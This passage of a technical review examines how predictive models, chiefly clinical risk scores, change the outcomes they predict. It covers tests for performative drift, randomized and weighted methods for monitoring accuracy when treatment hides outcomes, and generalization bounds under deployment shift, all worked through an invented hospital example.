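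The default settings were an input between −1 and 1 with two bands, trials of 1,000 cases, and windows of 100 cases at each end of a trial. The test ran once, after 100,000 cases (100 trials), with a significance threshold of 0.01. In simulations of self-defeating feedback, the detection rate was 4% for the weakest feedback, 50% when the feedback was ten times stronger, and 100% when it was a hundred times stronger.

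The method reported feedback in 0% to 20% of runs that had none. A threshold of 0.01 should produce false detections in only about 1% of runs, though Gower-Winter and colleagues consider the observed rate low. One possible reason for the excess is that the Mann–Whitney test assumes the two lists of changes are independent, but they are mirror images because the shares of correct and wrong predictions add up to 1. This dependence alone would raise the false-detection rate to about 7% for each class.

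The method worked well despite sudden outside changes unless they happened more often than the pattern switched. A gradual change can still lead to a wrong result if a cluster of cases moves from one band to the other within a trial. The method also failed completely on a dataset of credit card transactions with simulated feedback, in which only 0.17% of the transactions were fraudulent.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also let a model handle some of the cases, and detection became noticeably worse when a model that itself caused drift handled a quarter of them. Such a model soon stabilizes the stream, leaving no further change to detect. ADWIN, a standard drift detector, did better than the checkerboard on weak feedback when paired with this model, but it cannot distinguish performative drift from intrinsic drift.

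The checkerboard method misses drift that affects only the outcomes. For example, an alert that prevents events does so for the first 100 patients of a trial as well as for the last 100, so the share of correct predictions is about the same in both groups and the method detects no drift.

This test also makes about half of all predictions wrong, because each band receives each prediction half of the time. Over 100,000 cases, that is about 50,000 mistakes, which a video platform might accept but a hospital could not.

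### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl's 2026 method tests directly for outcome performativity. For each person, the team tosses a fair coin to decide whether to issue a prediction of 0 or 1, then waits for the outcome. The team compares the two groups' event rates with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if the rates were equal. Because the coin toss makes the groups alike on average in everything except the prediction, a real difference between them must be an effect of the prediction. The test doesn't need a model, so a team can run it while still collecting training data.

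The number of people needed depends on the event rates α₀ and α₁ that follow the two predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula for the size of each group is

N = χ² · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where χ² is the critical value of the test, 3.841 for a significance threshold of 0.05. For event rates of 0.10 and 0.08, the numerator in brackets is 0.36 − 0.0324 = 0.3276 and the denominator is 0.0008. Their ratio is 409.5, so N is about 1,570 people per group.

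This number is too small for a reliable test. The formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the critical value, so the actual statistic falls below that value by chance about half of the time. The test therefore has a power of only about 50%, meaning that it misses a real difference of this size about half of the time. Researchers usually want a power of at least 80%, which requires replacing 3.841 with about 7.85 and roughly doubling each group to about 3,200 people.

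Large effects take far fewer people to detect. For the hospital's 200 high-risk patients, with rates of 0.40 and 0.20, the formula gives 40 people per group, and 80% power requires about 82 per group, so randomly showing the alert for 100 of the 200 would be enough. If the hospital instead randomized alerts among all 1,000 patients and the treatment helped only the high-risk ones, the rates would be 0.12 and 0.08, and each group would need about 880 people for the same power.

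Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with a given number of people. With 1,000 people per group and event rates around 10%, differences of less than about 2.6 percentage points fall into such a region even by their lenient formula.

The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. If an alert helps some patients and harms others, the effects can cancel out, as they can in a calibration check. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that the test can therefore detect that predictions influence outcomes but cannot rule it out. Testing each kind of patient separately would help, but each group would need enough people.

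A randomized test can also overstate the effect of full deployment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that changing one person's prediction is different from changing everyone's if people affect one another. Suppose the hospital's nurses have time to treat only 100 patients. If 100 of the 200 patients receive an alert, nurses treat them all, and their event rate falls by 0.20. If all 200 receive one, nurses still treat only 100, and the average event rate falls by 0.10.

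Gower-Winter and Krempl compared their random-assignment test with an earlier method by Adam and colleagues, which checks whether a deployed model's sensitivity differs from its sensitivity on historical data. In simulations where only wrong predictions changed outcomes, the random-assignment test detected the model's influence more consistently while using a tenth of the data. The earlier method did worse because an accurate model makes few wrong predictions, so its sensitivity hardly changes. The comparison is not exact, because Gower-Winter and Krempl had to rebuild the earlier method from its written description.

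### A trial on shopping data

Gower-Winter and Krempl know of no dataset collected to study outcome performativity, so they used the Open Bandit Dataset from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had put recommended items in random positions for some visitors. They treated the left and right positions as the two predictions and a click as the outcome.

An item's position made a significant difference in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's result would still be significant after correcting for running two tests. Position could still have an effect in the women's data that was too small to detect.

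They then drew repeated samples from both datasets. In the men's data, the test detected the effect 52% of the time with 100,000 recommendations and 9% of the time with 10,000. In the women's data, it gave a positive result in less than 5% of samples of either size. The test needs large samples because clicks are rare and the effect is tiny.

This shows that the test can work on real records, but an item's position on a page is closer to the action that follows a prediction about the customer than to the prediction itself. The same is true in the search experiment, where Mendler-Dünner and colleagues moved Google's results.

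### When random predictions are unethical

If the hospital assigned alerts at random among all 1,000 patients, about 100 high-risk patients would get none, and 20 more of them would have the event than if all 100 had been treated. About 400 low-risk patients would get an unnecessary alert. A random prediction of death could lead doctors to give only comfort care to a patient who would have survived. In lending, random predictions would mean random interest rates, which regulation prevents, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that if an effect is too subtle to detect with an acceptable test, and no other method can detect it, deploying a model may be inappropriate.

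Another option is to withhold the score from some people at random rather than show a false one. Nobody acts on wrong information, but the people in this hold-out group may miss a useful treatment. Fybish and Susnjak note that such groups are hard to implement for models that predict hospital readmission and death.

Another way is to randomize only the people near the cut-off, for whom the right decision is least clear. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, cite a study of college aid in Nebraska in which the top-ranked students received aid, the lowest-ranked did not, and those in between were assigned at random. They calculate how much this design helps in a simple case where half of the people receive the treatment and outcomes follow a straight line in each group. Comparing people on either side of a strict cut-off requires four times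 as many people as randomizing everyone to get an equally precise estimate. Randomizing only the middle half requires about 1.7 times as many. The design would not help the invented hospital, where every score is either 0.40 or 0.05 and nobody is near the cut-off.

A team can also add a little random noise to every prediction. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed this method for a search engine whose many models feed into one another. They regress each later prediction on the noise in the earlier one. The noise is independent of everything else, so any relation between the two must be feedback. The standard error of the estimated feedback is

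(spread of the later predictions) / (spread of the added noise × √n)

If the response has a spread of 0.5 and the noise added to the predictions has a spread of 0.25, 100,000 cases give a standard error of about 0.006 for the estimated feedback. With half as much noise, the same precision would require four times as many cases. The pilot study used historical logs to which the researchers had added artificial feedback. It recovered the approximate shape of that feedback but did not measure any real feedback.

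The method of Wager and colleagues detects effects on later predictions, not on outcomes, although a team could regress outcomes on the noise in the same way. Small noise reveals only the effects of small changes. If the hospital's alert has a cut-off of 0.25, noise that moves a score from 0.40 to 0.38 or 0.42 does not change the patient's care.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) observes that modern AI systems select and generate content partly at random, so ordinary use produces many small experiments. To learn from these experiments, the operator has to log at least one item that the system could have shown but did not, and how likely the system was to choose it compared with the item it showed.

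An algorithm with no randomness can still provide some evidence of whether its predictions change outcomes. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) shows how to use its recommendations as an "instrument", something that changes who receives a treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose a model alerts clinicians when a patient's risk score is above a cut-off. They treat 50% of patients just above the cut-off and 10% of those just below it, and the event rate is 5 percentage points lower just above. The alert changed the treatment of 40% of these patients, so treatment lowered their risk by 5/0.40 = 12.5 percentage points. This estimate applies only to patients near the cut-off whose treatment depended on the alert, and it is wrong if the alert also led nurses to watch them more closely.

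## How can accuracy be monitored when treatment hides the outcome?

A team can monitor a model's accuracy when treatment hides the outcome if some patients with each score go untreated and the team knows how they differ from the treated patients. A treated patient's record doesn't show what would have happened without the treatment, so to learn about the untreated risk, the team needs untreated patients, records from before the alert, or results from a trial of the treatment.

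### What "accurate" means

The team first has to decide whether to measure the model's accuracy for untreated risk, its accuracy for recorded outcomes, or its benefit to patients. In the invented hospital, the score of 0.40 still matches the untreated risk but not the recorded outcomes. Neither comparison measures how much the model helps. The alert prevents 40 events, but if staff ignored it, it would prevent none, and the score would match the untreated risk just as well.

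To measure the benefit of the score, the hospital would have to compare patients whose doctors see it with similar patients whose doctors do not. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know that person's risk without treatment. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) gives the example of American guidelines on statins, which recommend the drugs to many people aged 40 to 75 if their risk of cardiovascular disease without statins exceeds 7.5%. A model fitted to recorded outcomes, including those of people who started statins, would underestimate this risk and could wrongly place some people below the threshold.

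Checking the model more often does not remove the need to choose. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) propose comparing each prediction with the outcome as it arrives and using the result to update the model. This would catch intrinsic drift much sooner than present practice does. The developers of EuroSCORE, a heart surgery score, took 13 years to replace it. But in the invented hospital, a system that used the recorded outcomes would keep comparing the predicted 0.40 with the recorded 0.20 and lower the score, as naive retraining does.

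### Why untreated patients alone give the wrong AUC

Suppose 20 of the 200 alerted patients go untreated for reasons unrelated to their risk, such as a short drug shortage. About 8 have the event, which gives an estimated untreated risk of 0.40, as the model predicted. The standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 20) ≈ 0.11, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.61. One month of data is therefore too little to rule out that the model overestimates the risk by a factor of two. After five such months, with 100 untreated patients, the standard error would be about 0.05.

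The AUC is harder to recover. The hospital's untreated patients are the 800 with low scores and these 20, so high scores make up 2.4% of the group instead of 20%. Only 8 of the 48 untreated patients who have the event had a high score. The AUC among untreated patients is therefore 0.58, although the model's true AUC for the untreated outcome is still 0.77. The average squared error, by contrast, makes the model look more accurate than it is. It is 0.052 among the untreated patients, compared with 0.086 for all 1,000 patients before the alert, because treatment has removed most of the hard-to-predict patients from the group.

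Inverse-propensity weighting corrects the mix. It gives each untreated patient the weight

1 / P(no treatment | X)

A high-scoring patient had a 10% chance of going untreated, so each of the 20 untreated high-scoring patients counts as 10. Each low-scoring patient counts as one. The weighted group has 200 high-scoring patients with 80 events and 800 low-scoring patients with 40 events, the same as before the alert. The AUC is again 0.77 and the squared error 0.086. Boyer and colleagues prove that such weighting gives valid estimates of squared error, AUC and calibration even if the model being tested is poor.

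### When weighting works

One of the three conditions that Boyer and colleagues list is consistency, which means that an untreated patient's recorded outcome is the outcome under standard care. This condition fails if nurses who see the alert watch the 20 untreated patients more closely. Weighting also cannot correct label contamination, because the weights adjust for who received treatment, not for how staff recorded the event.

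Conditional exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, treatment does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. Suppose again that doctors can distinguish at the bedside between 100 patients with an untreated risk of 0.60 and 100 with an untreated risk of 0.20. They leave 10 of the sicker patients untreated, of whom 6 have the event, and 50 of the others, of whom 10 have it. The risk estimated from the untreated patients is 16/60 = 0.27, so the model seems to overestimate the risk by half. If the records include what the doctors noticed, the team can give each untreated patient in the sicker group a weight of 10 and each in the other group a weight of 2. The estimate is then (60 + 20)/200 = 0.40. If the records do not include it, the team cannot detect the error from them.

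Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. Adding more characteristics to the weights makes exchangeability more plausible but positivity less so. If doctors had treated all of the sicker 100, a record of the bedside signs would not help, because no such patient would have gone untreated.

Estimates become unreliable well before positivity fails completely:

| Untreated among the 200 | Weight of each | Expected events | Standard error of the estimated risk |
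|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| 0 | – | – | No estimate |

As doctors come to trust the model, they leave fewer patients untreated, and the hospital moves down this table. Lenert and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an accurate model is more likely to cause this problem. With four untreated patients, one more event raises the estimated risk by 25 percentage points. With none, collecting more data doesn't help, and the hospital would have to create a hold-out group to measure the untreated risk again.

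The weights also become wrong when doctors' trust in the model changes. Suppose the team calculated its weight of 10 when doctors left 20 high-scoring patients untreated, and doctors now leave only 10 untreated. The weighted group then contains 100 high-scoring patients instead of 200, and the AUC appears to fall from 0.77 to 0.71. Feng and colleagues think a hospital is unlikely to estimate the weights accurately over time, because changes in doctors' trust are hard to predict.

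### What the correction changes

A team can choose the wrong model if it measures accuracy against the wrong outcome. Boyer and colleagues simulated data in which about half of the people received a treatment that lowered the outcome. They fitted an ordinary model and a weighted one to predict the outcome without treatment. Measured against everyone's recorded outcomes, the ordinary model had the lower squared error, 2.9 against 5.5. The true errors for the untreated outcome were 3.6 for the ordinary model and 1.0 for the weighted one, and a weighted evaluation recovered both figures.

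Boyer and colleagues found the same reversal in data on 4,149 Americans, 288 of whom had a heart attack, a stroke or a related death. On recorded outcomes, the ordinary model had a squared error of 0.069 and the model for risk without statins 0.072. They then estimated in three ways the error each model would have if no one took statins: by weighting, by modeling the error of people who did not take them, and by a "doubly robust" combination that is valid if either of the other two is. The model for risk without statins had the smaller error in all three estimates, though the differences were small.

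The three methods disagreed about the size of the error. For the ordinary model they gave 0.109, 0.086 and 0.090. Boyer and colleagues conclude that at least one of the auxiliary models was probably wrong, so the ranking deserves more confidence than any of the numbers. (They also write that the correction lowered the AUC, but their table shows that it rose, from 0.71 to between 0.72 and 0.75.)

When patients can start treatment at any time, the event rate among those never treated can also overstate the untreated risk. Suppose 100 patients have the same untreated risk, and without treatment 20 would have the event in the first half of the year and 20 in the second. At mid-year, doctors start treating a random half of the remaining 80. The never-treated group then consists of the 20 patients with early events and 40 others, 10 of whom have the event later. Its event rate is 30/60 = 50%, although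 the untreated risk is 40%. Patients with early events are overrepresented because they had no time to start treatment.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, solve this by following each patient only until treatment starts and then giving more weight to similar patients who remain untreated. In the example, the 40 patients still untreated at mid-year count double, which gives 20 + 20 = 40 events among 100. In their simulations, testing the model for never-treated patients only on those who stayed untreated made it appear to rank patients better than it did. This bias is the opposite of the one in the invented hospital, so a team cannot assume that the untreated group gives a cautious estimate. When they broke the conditions for their method, it was still less biased than using the untreated group alone in 58 of 64 comparisons.

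Keogh and van Geloven also tested predictions for 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver. On average, the model predicted that 54.1% would die or become too ill for the list within three years without a transplant, and 11.7% with one. Its c-index, a version of the AUC for events over time, was 0.75 for the risk without a transplant and only 0.56 for the risk with one. A model can therefore predict outcomes well under one treatment option and poorly under another. A review they cite found 13 studies of predictions under a stated treatment, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

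### Monitoring calibration among untreated patients

Feng and colleagues avoid weights in their 2022 paper by monitoring calibration instead of the AUC. Calibration compares patients who have the same score, so it does not matter how many of them go untreated. If a score of 40% is right, about 40% of the untreated patients with that score have the event, whether the hospital leaves 100 or 20 of them untreated.

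This works under either of two conditions. One is conditional exchangeability, which here means that untreated patients are typical of all patients with the same score. If doctors also rely on other recorded information, the team can compare patients who match on that too.

The other condition allows doctors to use information that is not in the records, provided that the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose doctors leave the healthier-looking patients untreated, so that the risk without treatment is 0.30 in this group and 0.40 among all high-scoring patients. If a new variant raises both risks by 0.10, the event rate in the untreated group still rises by the correct amount, although it is too low both before and after. The condition fails if doctors respond to the variant by treating more of the sickest patients, because the event rate among those left untreated might then stay at 0.30.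 In a simulation where doctors changed their choices at the same time as the risk changed, the chance of detecting the change in risk fell by 30%.

Feng and colleagues use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from industrial quality control, to detect changes quickly. In its simplest form, the chart adds up the outcome minus the predicted risk for each untreated patient. An untreated patient with a score of 0.40 adds 0.60 if the event happens and subtracts 0.40 if it does not, so the average change is zero when the score is right. If the risk without treatment rises to 0.60, each such patient adds 0.20 on average. With 20 such patients a month, the total rises by about 12 in three months, while chance alone would typically move it by about 4.

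The chart uses the largest total over all possible starting dates, so a long period of good performance cannot hide a recent fault. It raises an alarm when this total crosses a control limit. The team sets the limit by simulating many sequences of outcomes in which nothing has changed and choosing a value that only a fixed share of them cross. The limit adjusts as the mix of untreated patients changes. If the model's initial calibration is unknown, the team must estimate it from an initial group of patients, and false alarms are too frequent when that group is small.

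The method controls false alarms without positivity, but it cannot detect a change among patients who are always treated. If doctors treat all 200 high-scoring patients, the chart contains only patients with a score of 0.05, and it would stay flat even if the untreated risk of the 200 doubled. Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This treatment pattern greatly delayed the alarm when the risk changed most among high-risk patients, but made little difference when the change was equally large among low-risk patients.

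Retraining also delays alarms. After a large simulated change, the median alarm came 80 patients later if the model kept updating. After a small change, the chart raised no alarm in more than half of the runs, often because the updates had already corrected the model. The team has to use different patients for retraining and for monitoring so that the model isn't tested on the outcomes it was trained on.

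### A test during the pandemic

Feng and colleagues tried the chart on records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated and monitored the others from December 2019. The chart's total began to rise in May 2020, and the chart raised an alarm late that year.

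Feng and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the alarm: the anesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and the coronavirus had affected many patients' health. The change in drug use is also a problem for their method, which assumes that patients with the same score are exchangeable. If doctors began giving two drugs to different patients, the group that received fewer drugs also changed, and the alarm might reflect this new selection rather than a change in risk.

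The test used old records of patients whose doctors had not seen the model's predictions. It shows that the chart can detect drift when doctors treat some patients on their own initiative, but not how the chart performs when the model's predictions determine who goes untreated. When Feng and colleagues retrained the model after every 10 patients and began monitoring in October 2020, the chart detected no change in calibration, and the model's AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.63.

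### Which kind of failure should raise an alarm?

A model can fail in one group of patients while its average accuracy barely changes. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, a paper published at a conference in 2024, therefore compared three criteria for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to the hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. The model gives one risk if the patient has a follow-up appointment within five days and another if not. The monitor raises an alarm when it finds evidence against the criterion:

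- Average predictive values stay above set thresholds. These are the PPV and the negative predictive value, the share of patients labeled low-risk who do not have the event.
- Predictive values stay above set thresholds in each of several named groups of patients.
- Predictions are not over-confident in any group. A prediction is over-confident if it is above 50% and higher than the true risk, or below 50% and lower than the true risk, by more than a set tolerance.

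For each criterion, the team can either let clinicians choose the care or assign it at random with known probabilities. Monitoring predictive values requires inverse-propensity weights. If clinicians choose the care, the team also needs a preliminary phase after deployment to learn how clinicians respond to the model. Checking for over-confidence requires no weights, because it compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the care they received. This check still assumes exchangeability unless care is assigned at random.

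Feng and colleagues simulated a change in patients' risk at time 500, with one new patient at each time. They varied which kind of care the change affected, whether it reached all patients or only some, and whether its size was 10 or 20 percentage points, for a total of 12 settings. They also included a naive monitor that used the recorded predictive values without correction.

The naive monitor was the fastest when the whole population changed, but partly because the recorded PPV had already fallen when clinicians began to act on the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the methods that corrected for treatment, checking for over-confidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change, especially when the change was small or affected few patients.

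The over-confidence check performed best even though Feng and colleagues set the alarm limits in a way that made the two criteria based on predictive values more sensitive. But the simulated changes always raised risks below 50% and lowered risks above it, which makes predictions over-confident. The check would miss a change in the other direction. If a milder variant cut the untreated risk of the invented hospital's 200 patients from 0.40 to 0.20, their score of 0.40 would be twice the true risk, but the check would not flag it, because a score below 50% counts as over-confident only if it is too low.

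An alarm from this check is also harder to interpret, because it may mean either that the model has deteriorated or that it was never well calibrated for some small group. Feng and colleagues still consider the check a reasonable choice for their readmission model, where clinicians choose the care, though the developers might have to recalibrate the model first.

Randomly assigning follow-up appointments helped only in some settings. Without random assignment, most patients in the simulation had no appointment. Randomizing gave more patients one, so the monitors detected changes in risk sooner among patients with an appointment but later among those without. It helped the criteria based on predictive values most, because it made the weights less extreme, and it made little difference for over-confidence. A hospital that plans to randomize care for monitoring should therefore first work out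 which patients it sees too few of.

### Getting more from a randomized trial

If a hospital randomizes the treatment, it can measure accuracy in the control group. Randomizing also keeps the program running, whereas pausing it could leave its staff without work. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that using only the control group wastes the treatment group's data, and propose a way to use both.

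Suppose the invented hospital randomizes the treatment among all 1,000 patients, and it helps only those with high scores. The AUC is 0.77 in the control group and 0.66 in the treated group, so averaging the two gives 0.71. Chen and colleagues instead correct the treated group in two ways and average the results. One method uses the control group to estimate each person's untreated risk, then uses those estimates to weight the treated patients. The other estimates how many events the treatment prevented and adds them back. For example, 20 of the 100 high-scoring treated patients have the event, and the estimated effect is 20 percentage points, so the second method raises the count to 40. Each method recovers the control group's AUC of 0.77.

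The researchers tested their method on a trial of 1,518 patients discharged from a Michigan hospital, some of whom received phone calls to prevent readmission. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model from Epic predicted readmission better than its existing score. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the researchers needed more than 1,000 patients using the control group alone, but 200 with their method.

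Using everyone instead of the 42% in the control group would by itself give about 2.4 times as much data, so the rest of the fivefold gain probably came from the fitted models of risk and treatment effect. The estimate is unbiased only if those models are, and Chen and colleagues advise checking the models' quality first. The method also needs a control group, so it cannot help a hospital that treats everyone above a cut-off. That practice is common, and it also makes weighting impossible.

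### When almost nobody goes untreated

A team with few untreated patients can make predictions for a world where treatment is less common, instead of one without any treatment. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) does this with "incremental interventions", which multiply each patient's odds of treatment by a fixed factor. If the hospital treats 180 of the 200, the odds are 9 to 1. Halving them would leave 36 patients untreated instead of 20, and the expected event rate would be 0.24. Each untreated patient then counts as 1.8 patients instead of 10, so the estimate is much more stable, but it does not give the untreated risk.

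Another option is to check whether a model's predictions agree with one another. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) requires the risk a model predicts for a patient with a treatment to match the risk it predicts once the patient has started that treatment, if nothing else has changed. Suppose a patient with a blood pressure of 140 has a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease, and a drug would cut that risk by a fifth by lowering the pressure to 130. A common type of model predicts an 8% risk with the drug. At the next visit, it lowers the risk once for the drug and again for the lower blood pressure, and gives 6.4% instead of 8%.

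In records of 4 million British patients, this type of model gave inconsistent estimates over time, but a version that kept using patients' blood pressure from before treatment did not. Checking for consistency doesn't require untreated patients, but a consistent model can still be wrong.

The recorded outcomes of treated patients can also be used to estimate the treatment's effect. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) sets out when a model fitted before a treatment came into use can estimate the outcomes patients would have had without it. In the invented hospital, the predicted rate of 0.40 minus the recorded rate of 0.20 gives an effect of 20 percentage points. This assumes that the model is still right about the untreated risk, so the same 0.20 cannot also test the model. A high AUC does not by itself show that the assumption holds. If a trial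 elsewhere had shown that the treatment halves the risk, the team could test the model by doubling the recorded rate to 0.40 and comparing that with the predicted rate, provided that the treatment worked equally well for its own patients.

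## What do generalization bounds still guarantee after deployment?

After deployment, a generalization bound still limits the model's error on people like those in the old records, whose care did not depend on the model. It applies to people whom staff now treat because of a high score only if the team can put an upper limit on how far the model has shifted the data.

### What a generalization bound is

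A generalization bound limits the gap between a model's error on the records a team has and its error on new cases. Suppose a hospital tests its model on 1,000 patients before the alert goes live. The model predicts that the 200 high-scoring patients will have the event and the other 800 will not. It is wrong about 120 of the 200, who stay well, and 40 of the 800, who have the event, so its error is 160/1,000, or 0.160.

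If these patients are a random sample and the hospital chose the model beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality limits the role of chance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of n patients differs from the error on an unlimited number of new ones by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.043, so the error on new patients should be between 0.117 and 0.203. The inequality applies without any knowledge of the disease or how the model works. If the hospital used the same records to pick the best of 1,000 models, the margin would have to hold for all of them at once and would grow to 0.073.

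The proof assumes that new patients come from the same distribution as the records. The alert breaks this assumption, because 160 of the 200 labeled patients now stay well, and the error rises to 0.200. The bound still holds for the hospital without the alert, and collecting more of the old records only makes it a more precise bound on the error before the alert. With 10,000 patients, the range would be 0.146 to 0.174, which excludes the actual error of 0.200.

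### Adding the size of the shift

The simplest correction adds the total-variation distance between the old and new distributions to the bound. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. A model error is one such event, so the error rate changes by at most this distance. The same limit applies to the average of any loss between 0 and 1.

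To calculate the distance, we add up the absolute changes in the share of patients of each kind and divide by two.

| Kind of patient | Share before the alert | Share after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| High score, event | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| High score, no event | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Low score, event | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Low score, no event | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The distance is (0.04 + 0.04)/2 = 0.04, which equals the increase in error. The measured error, the margin for chance and this distance add up to 0.160 + 0.043 + 0.04 = 0.243, which is a valid upper bound on the error after deployment.

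The distance does not show whether the error will rise or fall. On the same records, the error of a rule that predicts no event for any patient would fall from 0.12 to 0.08. The correction applies only to measures that are averages over all patients, which excludes AUC and PPV. The same shift of 0.04 lowered the model's AUC by 0.10 and its PPV by 0.20.

When P(X) stays the same, the distance is the average absolute change in P(Y=1|X), here 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Estimating it from data therefore requires outcomes from after deployment, not just unlabeled inputs, and a team that has those outcomes can measure the new error directly. The correction is most useful before deployment, when the team needs another source for an upper limit on the distance. If trials suggest that the treatment lowers the risk by at most 25 percentage points, and only the 200 patients receive it, the distance is at most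 0.05. The team cannot confirm from records made before deployment that the trials' limit holds at this hospital, or that the alert leaves other patients' care unchanged.

### When the sample reacts too

Teams often test a model on a small group before releasing it more widely. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) derive generalization bounds for cases in which the model's predictions change this sample, the wider population or both. In one of their examples, a navigation company tests a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. Drivers avoid roads where the app predicts congestion, so the test data already depend on the model.

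Like the proof that retraining converges, the theory assumes that the loss is strongly convex and smooth, and that the next data distribution changes at most in proportion to changes in the model and the current distribution. A team can verify the assumption about the loss because it chooses the loss, but it can only observe how people respond to models it has deployed.

Under these assumptions, a retrained model's error on the original population exceeds its error on the latest sample by at most

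L · W + L · G · D · (m/n)^(1/p)

- L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a record changes.
- W is the distance between the original sample and its population.
- D is the largest distance between any two records.
- m/n is the share of people in the sample whose data change in one round, measured as the total-variation distance between successive samples.
- p is a number of at least 1 that sets the type of distance. With p = 1, it is the earth mover's distance.
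- G is 1 after one round of changes and grows with every further round. It may level off at 2, for example, if the data respond weakly, or reach 21 after six rounds if they respond strongly.

A larger sample reduces W but not m/n, the share of people who react, so the bound approaches zero only if that share does too. W shrinks slowly when records have many features. With 28 features and an outcome, halving W would take about 500 million times as many records.

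Rodemann and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. If a job center sends more people to training, it may help more of them, but the guarantee for new clients weakens. Their conclusion holds for the bound, but a growing upper limit on the error does not prove that the error itself grows. The trade-off also depends on the changes being uncontrolled. If the hospital showed its alert for a random 100 of the 200 high-risk patients, it would prevent about 20 events and also learn what the alert does, which it could not learn from the old records.

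In the worst case, people's responses to the predictions make the model more accurate on the sample and less accurate on the population. Suppose a pilot hospital withholds care from patients with high scores, which raises their risk from 0.40 to 0.60, while all other hospitals treat such patients and lower their risk to 0.20. The model's error is 0.12 in the pilot and 0.20 elsewhere. Each distribution has moved by 0.04 from the original, but in opposite directions, so the pilot understates the error elsewhere by 0.08. If we don't know how people will respond, a bound has to allow for this gap.

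The theory estimates the share of the population that will react from the share of the sample that did. This is reasonable if the sample is random. If a company tested its app only in San Francisco, it cannot tell from that data whether drivers elsewhere react as often.

Rodemann and colleagues advise using the initial model, which has the tightest bound, and pooling the reactions from all rounds. Suppose three rounds have 1,000 people each, of whom 40, 20 and 30 react. With 95% confidence, the upper bound on the share of the population that reacts is about 5.0% using only the round with 40 reactions, and about 3.5% using the pooled data. This advice concerns only drift caused by the model. If a new disease variant has appeared, the initial model may be out of date however tight its bound.

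### Job seekers in Germany

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bounds with German labor market records. Many employment services predict who will remain unemployed for a long time and offer those people training, which should make the predictions self-defeating. Of the 60,147 people in the sample, all of whom lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3.0%) had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. For a logistic regression model refitted after these changes, they report with 95% confidence that the population error exceeds the sample error by at most about 0.3 nats. A nat is the unit of log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

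The bound is too loose to show that Rodemann and colleagues' models beat a constant forecast. Always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 0.69 nats. The models had an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.65, which typically lowers that loss by about 0.02 to 0.04 nats when both outcomes are equally common. The bound is many times larger than that improvement.

The figure of 0.3, the sum of 0.02 for sampling and 0.29 for the reaction, may also be too low. With the paper's constants (L and D both √5, and p = 2), the formula gives 5 × √0.030 = 0.87 for one round of reactions, three times the published 0.29. Setting p = 1 reduces this part to 0.15. The sampling part would be about 0.20 instead of 0.02, because with four features the proof takes a fourth root where the calculation takes a square root. The total is then about 0.35 with p = 1 or 1.07 with p = 2, and both totals rely on two unknown constants that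 the researchers set to 1.

The count of 1,816 doesn't measure performative drift either, because the records contain no predictions and a person's features can change within two weeks for many reasons. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise an illustration rather than an application. In the hospital, nobody could count the patients whose outcomes the alert changed, because each patient has only one observed outcome.

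In a partly simulated version, between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers receive training, and everyone who receives it is assumed to find work. The bound grows as more people receive training. With the paper's constants, the part due to the reaction is already 5.6 nats when 1% receive training and about 40 nats when half do. The same constants imply that the loss on a single person can never exceed about 5.3 nats, so the bound rules out no possible loss at any of these training levels.

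### When the form of the response is known

A team can get a much tighter guarantee if it knows how predictions change outcomes. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, assume that the response is linear:

new risk = a · old risk + b

One pair of numbers a and b applies to everyone whom the model labels as a future event, and another pair applies to everyone else. In the invented hospital, a is 0.5 for the 200 labeled patients and 1 for the other 800, and b is 0 for both groups. The error after deployment is then

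P(labeled) − 0.5 · P(labeled, event) + P(not labeled, event) = 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.200

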